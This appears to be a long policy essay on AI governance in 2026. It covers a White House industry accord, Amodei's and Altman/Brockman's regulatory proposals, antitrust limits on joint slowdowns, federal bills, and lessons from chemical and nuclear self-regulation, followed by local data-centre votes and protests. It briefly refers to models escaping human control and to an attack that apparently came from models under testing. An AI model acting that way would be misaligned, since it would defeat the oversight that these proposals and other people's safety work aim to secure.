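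The accord still improves on the 2023 commitments in one respect, by requiring an outside auditor. After 31 December, anyone can ask a company who its auditor is. However, the auditor's findings go to the company's own board, and none of the four layers includes publishing them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the government does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a method of testing. The deadlines are also awkwardly ordered, with the auditors due a month before the minimum standards. Since the companies will write those standards themselves, an auditor could truthfully certify that a company had followed weak rules.

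The administration has kept the question open. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) records that in October Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, led by four people including the FTC's chairman. Its report on AI's risks and opportunities is due within 120 days, at the beginning of February, just after the accord's last deadline.

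### Amodei's five principles

By the end of November Dario Amodei, who had signed the accord, was asking for compulsory rules. He argued that self-regulation is inadequate because a single company that ignores it could endanger the public, and that AI needs mandatory standards as aviation and medicines do. His outline would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) give its five principles in detail:

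- Companies would assess a model's risks when they start training it and when they start using it internally, as well as before release. They would have to disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology, hacking, loss of control and national security. Officials could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
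- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. An agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt.
- Officials could stop the training or use of a model that passed a set level of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

The accord also covers models in training, but the first two principles would make assessments and tests compulsory and let officials stop a model even if its developer never meant to release it. The Hugging Face attack came from models that were being tested, so a law that applied only at release would not have covered it.

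The fifth principle leaves the hardest decisions to an agency. Amodei prefers capability thresholds to limits on computing power, but proposes no figures. Better training methods would not weaken these thresholds, but an official who wanted to block a training run would have to rely on a forecast of the model's abilities or on tests of unfinished versions.

The waiting period is the most specific of the five, and its effect is easy to overestimate. If the previous model, which stays in use during the wait, lets researchers work at a fraction r of the speed the new one would allow, a wait of w days sets them back by

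delay = w × (1 − r)

If research with the old model runs at 80% of the speed it would with the new one, a 90-day wait sets research back 18 days, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted sets it back about three. If the new model doubles the speed of research, the 90-day wait sets it back 45 days. So the rule slows research most when each model is a big advance on the last, which is when a runaway is most likely. The rule also gives people two or three months to study a new model before it shapes its successor, however big the advance.

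The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the voluntary version is almost worthless. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six generations of models separate the start of recursive self-improvement from a decisive level of capability. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, and on the 80% assumption they would delay the research by only 17 days. The legal version would mean up to 540 days of waiting and a delay of up to 108 days. That would not satisfy Häggström either, because he compares the situation to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only sensible thing to do is stop the car.

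### The limit that Altman and Brockman propose

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want a limit on how far superintelligence may exceed people, and they would raise this limit as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. The test for the first threshold would mainly be whether people can still monitor what the models are doing. Altman and Brockman add that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control.

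They suggest measuring capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If p is the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that the model gives to the token that actually comes next, then

perplexity = 1 ÷ p

A model that typically gives the right token a 25% chance has a perplexity of 4. If it improves to 50%, its perplexity falls to 2. Developers can calculate perplexity with little compute and track it during training, which would make it easier to judge a model before it is finished.

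Comparing companies is harder because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a passage into 25 tokens, with a perplexity of 4, and a second gives the passage the same probability but splits it into 20 tokens. The second model's perplexity is 4^(25/20), or about 5.7, although it predicts the passage equally well. Regulators could correct for this by counting characters instead of tokens and using the same text for every company. OpenAI's published figures come from its own private code, so outsiders cannot check them. Perplexity also doesn't measure what a model gains from reasoning at length before it answers, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has conceded. A company's models could therefore become much more capable without crossing a perplexity threshold.

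Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* identifies larger gaps. Altman and Brockman do not say what the first limit should be, who would verify it or what would happen if a company ignored it. They rely on standards agreed among the companies and give governments no particular role, whereas Amodei wants the law to decide. Yet Altman also wrote on X that society will soon have to choose how far AI may surpass human intelligence, which is hard to reconcile with leaving the standards to a few laboratories. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that Altman called the proposal a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot.

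### Why rivals cannot simply agree to slow down

Both essays respond to the competitive risk of slowing down alone. OpenAI says its September pause came at a "real competitive cost", and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. If every company would slow down provided the others did, the obvious remedy is an agreement, but American competition law makes that risky.

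The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements outright, such as those to fix prices or limit output, and judge others by their effect on competition. An agreement to release better models more slowly looks rather like a limit on output, and good motives may not make it lawful. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that stopped engineers from competing on price. The engineers argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court held that the law does not allow the defence that competition itself is unreasonable.

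Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI business, on 18 September. They claim that the companies made an illegal deal six days earlier, when Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with Amodei's first essay. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes their complaint that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". Public endorsements of an essay are weak proof of a deal. Huamani (2026) explains in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself. Their lawyer shares the fear that AI could kill everyone, but he doesn't trust private agreements among the companies to prevent it.

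Amodei had asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Officials of both parties doubt companies need one. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cites Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, who enforced competition law under Biden, and Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division under Trump. The department and the FTC said in 2014 that companies could normally share technical information about cyberattacks, which is similar to sharing warnings about dangerous model behaviour. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said in September that his company was already discussing safety with Anthropic and Google and saw no need for a waiver.

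Most of these reassurances, though, cover only discussions of dangerous flaws, not agreements about when to train the next model. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of competition experts about a joint slowdown. Almost none wanted Congress to pass an antitrust exemption, and one recalled that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Many wanted official guidance, such as a letter from the Justice Department saying whether it would challenge a particular plan. Customers could still sue despite such a letter, and would receive three times their losses if they won. Even the regular meetings promised in the White House accord may raise antitrust concerns, according to Crowell & Moring.

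A law that imposed the same wait on every company would avoid most of this trouble. No company would need an agreement with its rivals, and each would know that its American competitors had to wait too.

### Bills that stop short of a ban

Congress has also been considering milder measures than the Sanders–Casar bill. The oldest is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced in the Senate in September 2025. In the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft in June 2026 and then split it up. Its safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. Some figures below come from Broadband Breakfast's report on the June draft, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), and may differ in the FRONTIER Act.

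| | Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10^26 training operations | Frontier developers, with duties that vary by size; the strictest began at $500 million in annual revenue in the June draft |
| Authority | Department of Energy | Licensed private auditors, overseen in the June draft by an office of the Commerce Department |
| Main duties | Join a testing programme; hand over code, data and the model itself on request | Publish plans for severe risks, report incidents, undergo audits (every six months in the June draft) |
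| Penalty | At least $1 million a day | Up to $1 million a day for each violation in the June draft |
| Expiry | Testing programme ends after seven years | Audit duties end after three years in the June draft |
| Status | Sent to a Senate committee in September 2025; not enacted | In a House committee in September 2026; not enacted |

The Senate bill has the heavier penalty, but it would not let the department block a release because of test results, however alarming. A company could release a model as long as it took part in the testing and supplied what the department asked for. Congress would receive a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, and the department would have to develop options that include nationalising AI development. The bill is meant to help the government work out what to do, an approach that made more sense in 2025 than it does now.

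The FRONTIER Act depends on private auditors, who would lose their licences if their work proved unreliable. The June draft defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, through weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or AI acting without meaningful supervision. Companies would have had 15 days to report a serious incident, or 24 hours if lives were in immediate danger, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes such auditing, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to act early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". Amodei's second and fifth principles would give it that power.

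In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a full House vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The Democrats' victories in the midterm elections have made some safety law more likely, but probably not until the next Congress. Three export bills that Amodei supports could pass sooner, because lawmakers may attach them to a defence bill that must pass by the end of 2026. These bills would track exported AI chips, restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China and ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips there for 18 months, but they would not slow any American company down.

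### Whether rules protect the big companies

In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that companies shape the rules governing them to their own advantage, for instance by keeping rivals out. Sacks blamed Anthropic for a rush of state laws that he thought were damaging start-ups.

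The economic basis for this complaint is that much of the cost of obeying a rule is fixed, because a small company needs lawyers, auditors and safety reports just as a large one does. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but 40% for one that earns $50 million.

The usual reply is to exempt small companies, and Amodei defended California's law in 2025 partly because its main duties begin at $500 million in revenue. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, making the same point: "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way". An exemption answers Sacks's objection for start-ups, but it does less for a challenger that has just passed the threshold. At $500 million in revenue, the same compliance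 cost takes 4% of revenue, forty times the share the giant pays. Such a company can probably still afford an auditor if it can afford to train a frontier model.

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, raises a more troubling version of the objection. In The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, he says that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption want barriers that will "insulate their incumbency from challenge". Aidan Gomez, who co-founded the smaller AI company Cohere, objects to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules behind a waiver. Their argument is strong against letting the leading companies privately agree on a common pace, which is close to what Altman and Brockman propose. It is weaker against Amodei's waiting period, which would restrain whichever company had just trained a much better model and give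 its rivals time to catch up.

### Federal law and the states

While Congress debated, California, New York and Illinois passed safety laws for frontier models, and the Illinois law requires audits. Congress has been more divided over whether a federal law should override such laws than over the safety rules. The Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill, and an attempt to add a freeze to a defence bill also failed. That December, Trump ordered officials to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws they considered onerous, and the attorneys general of 22 states and the District of Columbia objected.

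The June draft and its successor bills would bar states from regulating how companies build AI models for three years, but states could still regulate how people use them. In return, the federal government would take over the three states' safety laws, according to Trahan's office. The office also says the legislation would override a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Labour unions and consumer groups rejected the draft within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

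Supporters of a federal override want to avoid conflicting state rules. Their concern is reasonable, because a company trains one model for the whole country, and the strictest large state can in effect decide for everyone. But states have acted while Congress has not, and an override would bind every state to whatever Congress managed to pass.

In his November essay, Amodei wrote that federal law should mainly set a minimum standard, with states free to go further in most areas, and that compliance should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it carelessly causes. Mowshowitz agrees on both points, although he would let federal law override state law on more ordinary subjects such as deepfakes. Anthropic's lobbying has been less consistent. According to Diario TI, TechCrunch recalled that a draft law from the company, which became known in October, would have overridden state laws.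 Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI argues that Anthropic lobbies for minimal oversight despite what its chief executive writes. Legislators can test Bullock's claim by asking the company to endorse a bill that contains all five principles and leaves state laws in place.

Three years is also a long time to bar states from acting. At the doubled pace METR measured at Anthropic, those three years would bring as much progress as the previous six. If the federal rules proved too weak during that time, only Congress could strengthen them.

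## Industries that policed themselves: chemicals after Bhopal, nuclear plants after Three Mile Island

The White House accord of 2026 leaves AI companies to check their own safety, with help from auditors they hire. Two older industries made similar arrangements. After Bhopal, American chemical makers adopted a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care. After Three Mile Island, the owners of nuclear power plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. Companies in Responsible Care cut their pollution no faster than companies outside it, though they may have had fewer accidents. Nuclear plants became far more reliable, probably in part because of INPO.

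### The chemical industry's promise

On 3 December 1984 a poisonous gas, methyl isocyanate, leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India. It killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people, according to Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008). Most Americans could not tell a careful chemical company from a careless one, so the whole industry's reputation suffered. The share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, as King and Lenox record in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000).

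Canadian companies started the Responsible Care programme in 1985, and the main American trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, ratified its own version in October 1989. Every member had to accept ten principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices. The codes covered emergencies and relations with neighbours, pollution, the safety of chemical processes, workers' health, transport, and what customers did with the products.

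The codes prescribed activities rather than results. The pollution code called for continuing cuts in waste but set no amount, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress each year, and the chief executive signed the assessment. The association's policy was to expel any member that persistently ignored the codes, but a decade later it had expelled none. One of its board members called this a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". This was partly because competition law limits the penalties that rivals can impose on one another.

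Some scholars thought the programme could work anyway, because executives could embarrass careless colleagues at meetings and companies could learn better methods from one another. Others expected heavy polluters to join to improve their reputations and then do very little.

### Comparing members with non-members

King and Lenox tested these predictions with a federal register in which factories must report the toxic chemicals they release. They followed 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. To compare chemicals of different toxicity, they used the "reportable quantity", the size of accidental spill that a company must report to the government:

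weighted emissions = sum of (pounds released ÷ reportable quantity)

The reportable quantity is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol. A plant that released 10 pounds of arsenic and 20,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol would therefore score 10 + 4 = 14.

Large plants usually release more pollution than small ones, and some products are dirtier to make than others, so King and Lenox estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally release in each year and each branch of the industry. They then measured how far each plant was above or below that amount, averaged the results for each company, and checked whether members improved faster than non-members.

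Members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, were dirtier than comparable companies when it began and improved more slowly afterwards. The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. Progress sped up after 1990, but only among companies outside the programme.

The conclusion that Responsible Care did not help is safer than the conclusion that it did harm. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. Few companies joined or left after 1990, so this test had few changes in membership to draw on. Members may also have reported their releases more fully than others did, which would have made them look dirtier.

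The evidence on accidents is more favourable. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a 69% reduction from an implied baseline of about 4.3. Matching members with similar non-members lowered the estimate to 0.66, or roughly 15% of that baseline. Both estimates favour the programme, but the gap between them is a reason for caution. The same two economists also found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%. These findings are compatible, because an explosion damages the company's own plant and injures its workers, while much of the harm from pollution falls on other people.

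### What outside certification added

In 1992 campaigners telephoned 192 plants in the programme and asked nine questions about policies that members were supposed to make public. Only 58% of the plants responded, and 17% of those, or about 19 plants, answered every question (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, 2014). The association introduced reviews by other companies in 1996, but when the campaigners repeated their test two years later, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to share the information.

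From 2005 the association required every member to have an outside auditor certify its management system and to renew the certificate every three years. This was the obvious remedy for the weaknesses King and Lenox had found. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King cites a federal report that credits his and Lenox's research with helping the programme achieve its promise.

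Later studies give little support to that claim. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with others before and after the change, using 821 plants between 1996 and 2010, and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years. An earlier draft of the second paper also found that members no longer had significantly fewer accidents than non-members after 1995. Either the early benefit had worn off or the rest of the industry had caught up.

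Serious accidents are rare, so these studies could have missed a modest improvement. But certification might in fact have changed little, because the auditors certified companies' management systems, and a company with an excellent system for setting targets can still set easy ones.

The American Chemistry Council says its members' rate of recorded injuries is almost three times better than that of the chemical industry as a whole. This does not show that the programme made them safer, because its members are mostly large companies, which differ from the rest of the industry in many other ways.

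Responsible Care protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King studied 92 accidents at American plants between 1980 and 2000, and measured how other chemical companies' shares moved over the next five days. Before Bhopal, an average accident cut the value of other companies in the same line of business by about 0.3%. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care the loss was 1.1%, and after the programme began it was negligible. Barnett and King suggest that members calmed outsiders by opening their plants to visitors and responding quickly to accidents. Companies outside the programme benefited as much as members did. If investors and neighbours worry less, a company that still pollutes heavily is under less pressure to stop.

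### How nuclear owners inspect one another

On 28 March 1979, part of a reactor's core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, in addition to obeying stricter federal rules. That December, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company with a licence to run a commercial reactor in the United States has belonged to it since, according to INPO's chapter in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). INPO now has 22 members, whose chief executives fill most of its board, and an annual budget of about $110 million.

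The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as a possible model for oil companies and described its methods in 2011. Every two years a team of about 20 people inspected each site. A third were permanent INPO staff, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one inspection. They spent two weeks preparing, two weeks at the plant, and one or two more writing and reviewing the report. They watched operators handle simulated emergencies and examined maintenance, training and attitudes to safety, then graded the plant from 1 (the best) to 5.

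Once a year, the president of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) gathered the chief executives in a private room and told them every plant's grade, from 1 (the best) to 5. Anyone whose plant had received a 4 had to explain the grade on the spot. A 5 meant that the plant had to shut down, though INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. At dinner, in front of a larger audience, INPO congratulated the plants that had received a 1.

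Utilities also pay less to insure plants with good grades. They buy cover against damage to their plants from a mutual company they own. A utility that left INPO would have to show this insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and in practice the insurer's board would soon discuss cancelling the utility's cover.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) keeps its reports confidential so that staff will talk frankly, but if a utility fails to report a breach of federal rules, INPO makes sure that the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), hears about it. INPO can also take a problem to a utility's board of directors and, as a last resort, suspend the utility's membership.

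INPO gained this authority over time. Some utilities challenged it during its first five years, and senior executives responded by strengthening INPO, according to a 2011 presentation at the think tank CSIS. The decisive case was Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania where INPO's inspectors had been reporting serious problems since 1984. Some employees slept during their shifts. The NRC ordered the plant to shut down, and when its owner submitted a plan to restart it, a panel convened by INPO condemned the plan. Several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

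### Better plants, and what else may have improved them

In 1980 a typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year. By the early 1990s it had one or two a year, and by the end of the decade less than one. Reactors produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000. INPO reports that the median plant is now available to produce more than 93% of its potential output, although unplanned shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two record years. The oil-spill commission reports that the industry's rate of radiation accidents fell to a sixth of its 1980s level.

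In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the best-known study of INPO, Joseph Rees concluded that it had greatly reduced the risk of nuclear accidents. He found that each utility had operated in isolation before Three Mile Island. Afterwards, their executives understood that an accident at any plant would hurt all of them, and they began to put pressure on the worst performers. Rees also gave much of the credit to the NRC, which he called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", because utilities knew it could punish anyone who ignored INPO.

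INPO's effect is difficult to separate from other changes in the same period. The NRC tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. Many reactors were still fairly new in 1980, and their operators learned from experience. From the late 1990s, several states opened their electricity markets to competition, which made an idle reactor more expensive for its owner, and bigger companies bought plants from smaller ones. Competition came too late to explain the earlier fall in shutdowns, but stricter rules and experience could explain it. Since every operator joined INPO, nobody can compare members with non-members as King and Lenox did for chemicals.

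Reliability is also an imperfect measure of safety. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid in one place. Inspectors from INPO and the NRC had visited the plant for years without catching it. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has criticised both bodies for inspecting some plants too leniently, and asks whether INPO can be impartial when the industry funds it.

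### Why the nuclear owners had more reason to cooperate

Self-regulation creates a temptation to free ride, which means enjoying an industry's good name while leaving others to pay for it. The temptation grows with the number of companies. Suppose that extra safety work costs one company c a year and saves the industry S a year in damage to its shared reputation, spread evenly over n companies. Leaving aside the damage an accident would do to the company's own plant, the work pays for that company only if

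S ÷ n > c

If the work costs $10 million and saves the industry $500 million, each company gains about $19 million in an industry of 26 companies, the number of nuclear utilities in 2011. In an industry of 160, the number of chemical firms that King and Lenox counted in Responsible Care in 1996, each gains only about $3 million. In practice, companies do not share the damage evenly, and large, well-known firms that mainly made chemicals were more likely to join Responsible Care.

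Nuclear owners also had more to lose than chemical companies from an accident at another company's plant. Public opposition after Three Mile Island had shown them that one accident could threaten the future of every nuclear plant, whereas people could not do without chemicals. Most utilities sold electricity in their own territories at regulated prices, so, unlike chemical companies, they could tell one another about their failures without helping a competitor.

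Defying INPO also carried heavier penalties than leaving Responsible Care. A utility risked its insurance, its executives' jobs and a visit from a regulator that could close the plant, while a chemical company lost its place in a trade association but could keep making chemicals. INPO also does not lobby, whereas the chemical association exists partly to protect its members from regulation. The oil-spill commission thought this difference important. Oil executives told the commission that the safety standards of their own lobbying group had sunk to the "lowest common denominator".

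Two programmes are too few to show which of these differences mattered most. A new test has begun. Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that several nuclear start-ups are reluctant to join INPO. If they stay out, they could benefit from the industry's safety record without submitting to its inspections, and an accident at one of their reactors would still hurt the rest of the industry.

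The AI industry meets some of these conditions. It has few frontier developers, which makes free riding easier to notice, and an accident at one damages trust in the others, as the Hugging Face attack did. But the companies compete fiercely and guard their methods, so they have good reasons not to let rivals inspect them. They have no equivalent of the nuclear industry's insurer, and no industry group that could hurt them by expelling them. The White House accord does not require a company to share a poor audit result with the other chief executives. No federal agency can now stop an unsafe model the way the NRC stopped the Peach Bottom plant, though Congress may yet pass a law that frightens the companies into policing one another.

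## Data-centre votes, protest, lawsuits and criticism of the companies

The chemical and nuclear industries began to regulate themselves after accidents turned the public against them. In 2026 AI companies came under public pressure too. Voters restricted data centres in dozens of towns, activists protested outside company offices, California sued OpenAI, and Pope Leo XIV asked governments to slow AI down. The votes blocked some data centres, but the other pressure has changed much less so far.

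### What voters did to data centres

On 3 November voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and in 40 cases they chose tighter limits, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* gives an early count of 45 measures, with 33 restrictions passed, six more on course to pass and five places yet to report any votes. The industry's one victory was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters decided not to require public hearings before officials approved large industrial projects.

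Only some of the measures ban data centres outright. Many in the Midwest cap a site's electrical demand at 25 megawatts, which allows ordinary data centres but keeps out the huge campuses AI companies want. Voters in Maine approved 180-day halts. One measure in Kansas imposes a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026).

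Local opposition has stopped some data-centre projects. More than 78% of voters in Sunbury, Ohio, backed a 25-megawatt cap that blocks Amazon's planned $2 billion data centre, according to Alaska Native News' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping*. In Upper Sandusky, also in Ohio, residents filled public meetings until Smartland Energy withdrew its zoning request for a $900 million project, and then they voted for a cap too. Voters in Monterey Park, California, banned data centres in June by 86% to 14%, when at least one project was almost ready to build, according to CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026). Residents of Port Washington, Wisconsin, voted two to one to restrict future data centres, but only after officials had approved a $15 billion campus for OpenAI and Oracle, Bisnow reports.

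Voters opposed data centres mostly for local reasons, and fear of superintelligence was not among the main ones. Jamil Davis, a Black Voters Matter organiser in northern Florida, heard about utility bills and data centres at almost every door, according to Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). Other opponents complained of air pollution and heavy water use, or wanted a say in what companies build near their homes.

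The data-centre restrictions won 77% of the vote, but only 265,967 people voted on them, according to *The midterms' biggest loser is a political lesson*, by Slade, Stockton and colleagues. Towns where residents had organised a measure were probably more hostile to data centres than average. But in an August survey by the news site Heatmap, 75% of Americans opposed data centres in their own communities, so the difference may be small.

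Slade and colleagues, who write for the advocacy group More Perfect Union, also count at least 47 winning congressional candidates who had called for a federal moratorium on data centres. Ohio's new governor, Amy Acton, supports a statewide one. Democrats did well across the country, so it is unclear how many of these candidates won because of the issue. But 56% of voters in an NBC exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress.

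Senator Sanders wants a national halt. His data-centre moratorium bill, which went to a U.S. Senate committee in March, would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres. It covers any site that develops or runs AI models at scale, and sites above 20 megawatts that have the dense power supply or liquid cooling AI chips often need. Congress would have to end the halt expressly, in laws that also ensured the following:

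- Federal officials review AI products before release and approve only those that are safe and effective.
- Workers benefit from AI, through policies that prevent job losses and share the companies' wealth.
- New data centres do not raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment. They receive no subsidies, create union jobs and need the consent of the communities they affect.

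Only the requirement for federal approval deals with the dangers the developers warned of. Even if officials could prove every model safe, the halt would continue until Congress had also dealt with unemployment and electricity bills. A strict reading of the environmental condition might rule out any large building. However, a later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting the conditions.

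### Whether fewer data centres would slow AI

Local limits will probably slow frontier AI very little. Suppose a company plans to double its computing power in a year, and voters block a share b of the new capacity. If it keeps growing at the same rate, it reaches its target late by

delay in months = 12 × log₂(2 ÷ (2 − b))

The delay is about 0.9 months if voters block 10% of the new capacity and about five months if they block half. A company that moves a blocked project to another town loses less. State laws also protect many projects that officials have already approved. Timing limits the effect further, because Amazon did not plan to start building in Sunbury until 2028, while Amodei's September forecast of a destructive swarm of agents was for the next 6 to 12 months.

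A 25-megawatt cap also leaves room for a lot of training. One of Nvidia's H100 chips needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so a site at the limit could run

25,000 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 18,000 chips

Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Companies could link several small sites for a larger training run, which would make a future treaty harder to enforce.

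Sanders's moratorium would have a much greater effect. It covers upgrades as well as new sites, and it would bar exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws, so American companies could not easily move their projects abroad. They could still shift existing chips from serving customers to training, and they would keep improving their methods. At the recent rate of improvement, one chip could do the work of eight after two years. The gain would probably be smaller, because researchers need computing power for the experiments that lead to better methods.

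The bill would also require quarterly public reports on every AI data centre, including its energy use. These reports would be valuable even without a halt, because anyone verifying a slowdown has to know where the computing power is.

Limits on construction also help companies that already have data centres. The National Law Review notes that existing sites face less new competition and may be able to charge higher rents. Higher rents would be a bigger problem for a start-up that rents its chips than for a company that owns a large campus.

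### Protest, and the groups' stand on violence

Groups that protest specifically against advanced AI are small. PauseAI, which the Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in 2023, wants an international treaty to pause the training of the most powerful models. It limits its members to lawful protest. Stop AI, a group from the San Francisco area, wants a permanent ban and uses nonviolent civil disobedience. Its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, and police have arrested several of them.

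In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI, went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco for about a month. Protesters outside Google DeepMind in London also refused food and asked Demis Hassabis to say publicly that his company would stop developing frontier models if the others did. Neither company agreed to the protesters' demands. Early in 2026 Hassabis expressed support for a joint pause, but there is no good evidence that the hunger strike influenced him.

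A year later, the chief executives' own warnings gave protesters something new to cite but did not bring many people onto the streets. On 17 September 2026 activists held a "Stop the AI Race" rally in San Francisco and planned to march past OpenAI and Anthropic to City Hall. Max Blair, one of the organisers, told KTVU that "we need a groundswell of public support". About two dozen people came (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*). More people signed the petition for a data-centre cap in Upper Sandusky, perhaps because it is easier to organise against a building that could raise electricity bills than against the training of an AI model.

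The Pro-Human Assembly, held in Washington two days before the rally, had more famous speakers. The Future of Life Institute organised it, and nearly 300 people attended, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026). Sanders and Steve Bannon spoke one after the other but disagreed about China. Sanders hoped that Trump and Xi Jinping would negotiate a treaty to pause advanced AI, while Bannon wanted to end technology exchanges with China and expel Chinese nationals from American laboratories. Their alliance may help to pass a domestic law on AI companies, but it would be much less useful for ratifying a treaty with China.

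The assembly did not persuade the people in power. The day before it, Trump had called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX". Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said that a moratorium would let China overtake the United States. But the House scheduled a vote on a bill to protect households from the energy costs of data centres, which suggests that Congress responded to complaints about household costs sooner than to fears of losing control of AI.

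A few people have turned to threats or violence. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a reported threat from a co-founder of Stop AI. The group said he had assaulted another member and given up on nonviolence, and that it had expelled him and warned the police. In April 2026 police arrested a man accused of throwing a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home, and PauseAI condemned the attack. Such attacks are wrong, and they would also hurt the movement by frightening employees who might otherwise sign a statement or speak to an evaluator.

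### California's case against OpenAI

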